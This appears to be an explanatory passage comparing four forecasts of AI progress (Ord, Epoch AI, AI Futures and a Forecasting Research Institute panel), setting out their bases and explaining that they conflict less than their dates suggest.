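| Ord | Appreciable slowing from 2027 | Judgement, informed by scaling curves and costs |
| Epoch AI | Cost of a given capability falls 5 to 10 times a year | Trend in time |
| AI Futures | Time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months | Trend in time |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | General AI around 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Judgement |

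None of the four forecasts comes directly from a fitted loss law. Ord's is the closest, but he says he is neutral on whether the pre-training laws will continue to hold. He argues that following them will become too expensive to bring the same practical gains.

The forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest. Costs could keep falling while progress at the frontier slows, and the time horizon on software tasks could reach a month long before AI outperforms professionals in every occupation. Ord and AI Futures disagree more directly, and both of their forecasts can be checked in 2027. The steady rise of the Capabilities Index up to September 2026 is consistent with Ord's forecast, since he expected most of the slowing later. He also warned that tests may overstate progress, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that developers can score automatically.
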